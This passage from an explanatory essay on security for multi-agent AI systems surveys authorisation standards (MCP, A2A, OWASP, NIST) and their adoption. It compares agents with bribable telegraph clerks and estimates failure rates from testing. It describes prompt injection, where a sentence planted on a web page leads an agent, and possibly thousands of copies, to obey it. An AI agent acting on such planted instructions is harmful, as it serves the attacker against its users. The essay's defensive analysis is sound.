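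NIST treats delegation through several agents as an open question, so WorkOS, which sells login software, advises companies with long agent chains to "expect to pioneer". One possible answer is a draft standard called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorisation through the chain and help narrow it at each hand-off.

| Source | Force | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Required once a server chooses to use authorisation | More than 3 million package downloads a week in 2025, according to Kong and colleagues, with no figure for how many servers use authorisation |
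| A2A | Authentication required, signed cards optional | Support from Microsoft, Atlassian and PayPal |
| OWASP's ASI07 | Advice | FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes it in a governance framework for financial firms |
| NIST's agent identity project | Questions and blog posts so far | More than 600 responses, but no finished guide to adopt |
| NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* | Proposed guidelines | An outline for predictive AI, and no draft yet for systems of several agents |

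Sotiropoulos and colleagues also report that GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposal for naming agents into production, and that Amazon and Microsoft refer to or embed OWASP's earlier threat guide. These examples don't show how many companies sign the messages between their agents.

### How far does the comparison with clerks hold?

The strongest objection to borrowing the telegraph's institutions is that they were designed for people with motives. The Blancs needed a corrupt operator, but an attacker can plant an instruction on a web page and have an agent obey it without any accomplice. The agent gains nothing by obeying, so inspectors have no unexplained wealth to look for, and higher pay or a longer prison sentence would not change what it does.

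This problem is worse when many agents run copies of the same model, because a sentence that misleads one copy may mislead thousands. Dismissing a clerk removed the problem at that station, but swapping one copy of a model for another doesn't help.

The comparison also understates how thoroughly a company can test and correct agents. A telegraph company couldn't copy an operator to test his response to different bribes, but a company can run an agent through thousands of planted instructions before using it, then give every copy the same correction. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a pipeline that receives 10,000 planted instructions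 a day could still average up to ten failures a day. The rate could also be higher in use than in testing, because attackers look for messages unlike the ones in the tests.

People and companies still run the relays and decide what they can do. A person published postmark-mcp, people operate the routers, and Amazon chose the default permissions that let one agent reach all the others in an account. Criminal law can deter people who tamper on purpose if the police can find them. When an honest agent obeys a planted sentence, the deploying company should bear the cost, because it chose the suppliers and the permissions. A company that had to refund every wrong booking would have a reason to pay for the 3,000 tests and to keep the user's card away from any agent that reads web pages.
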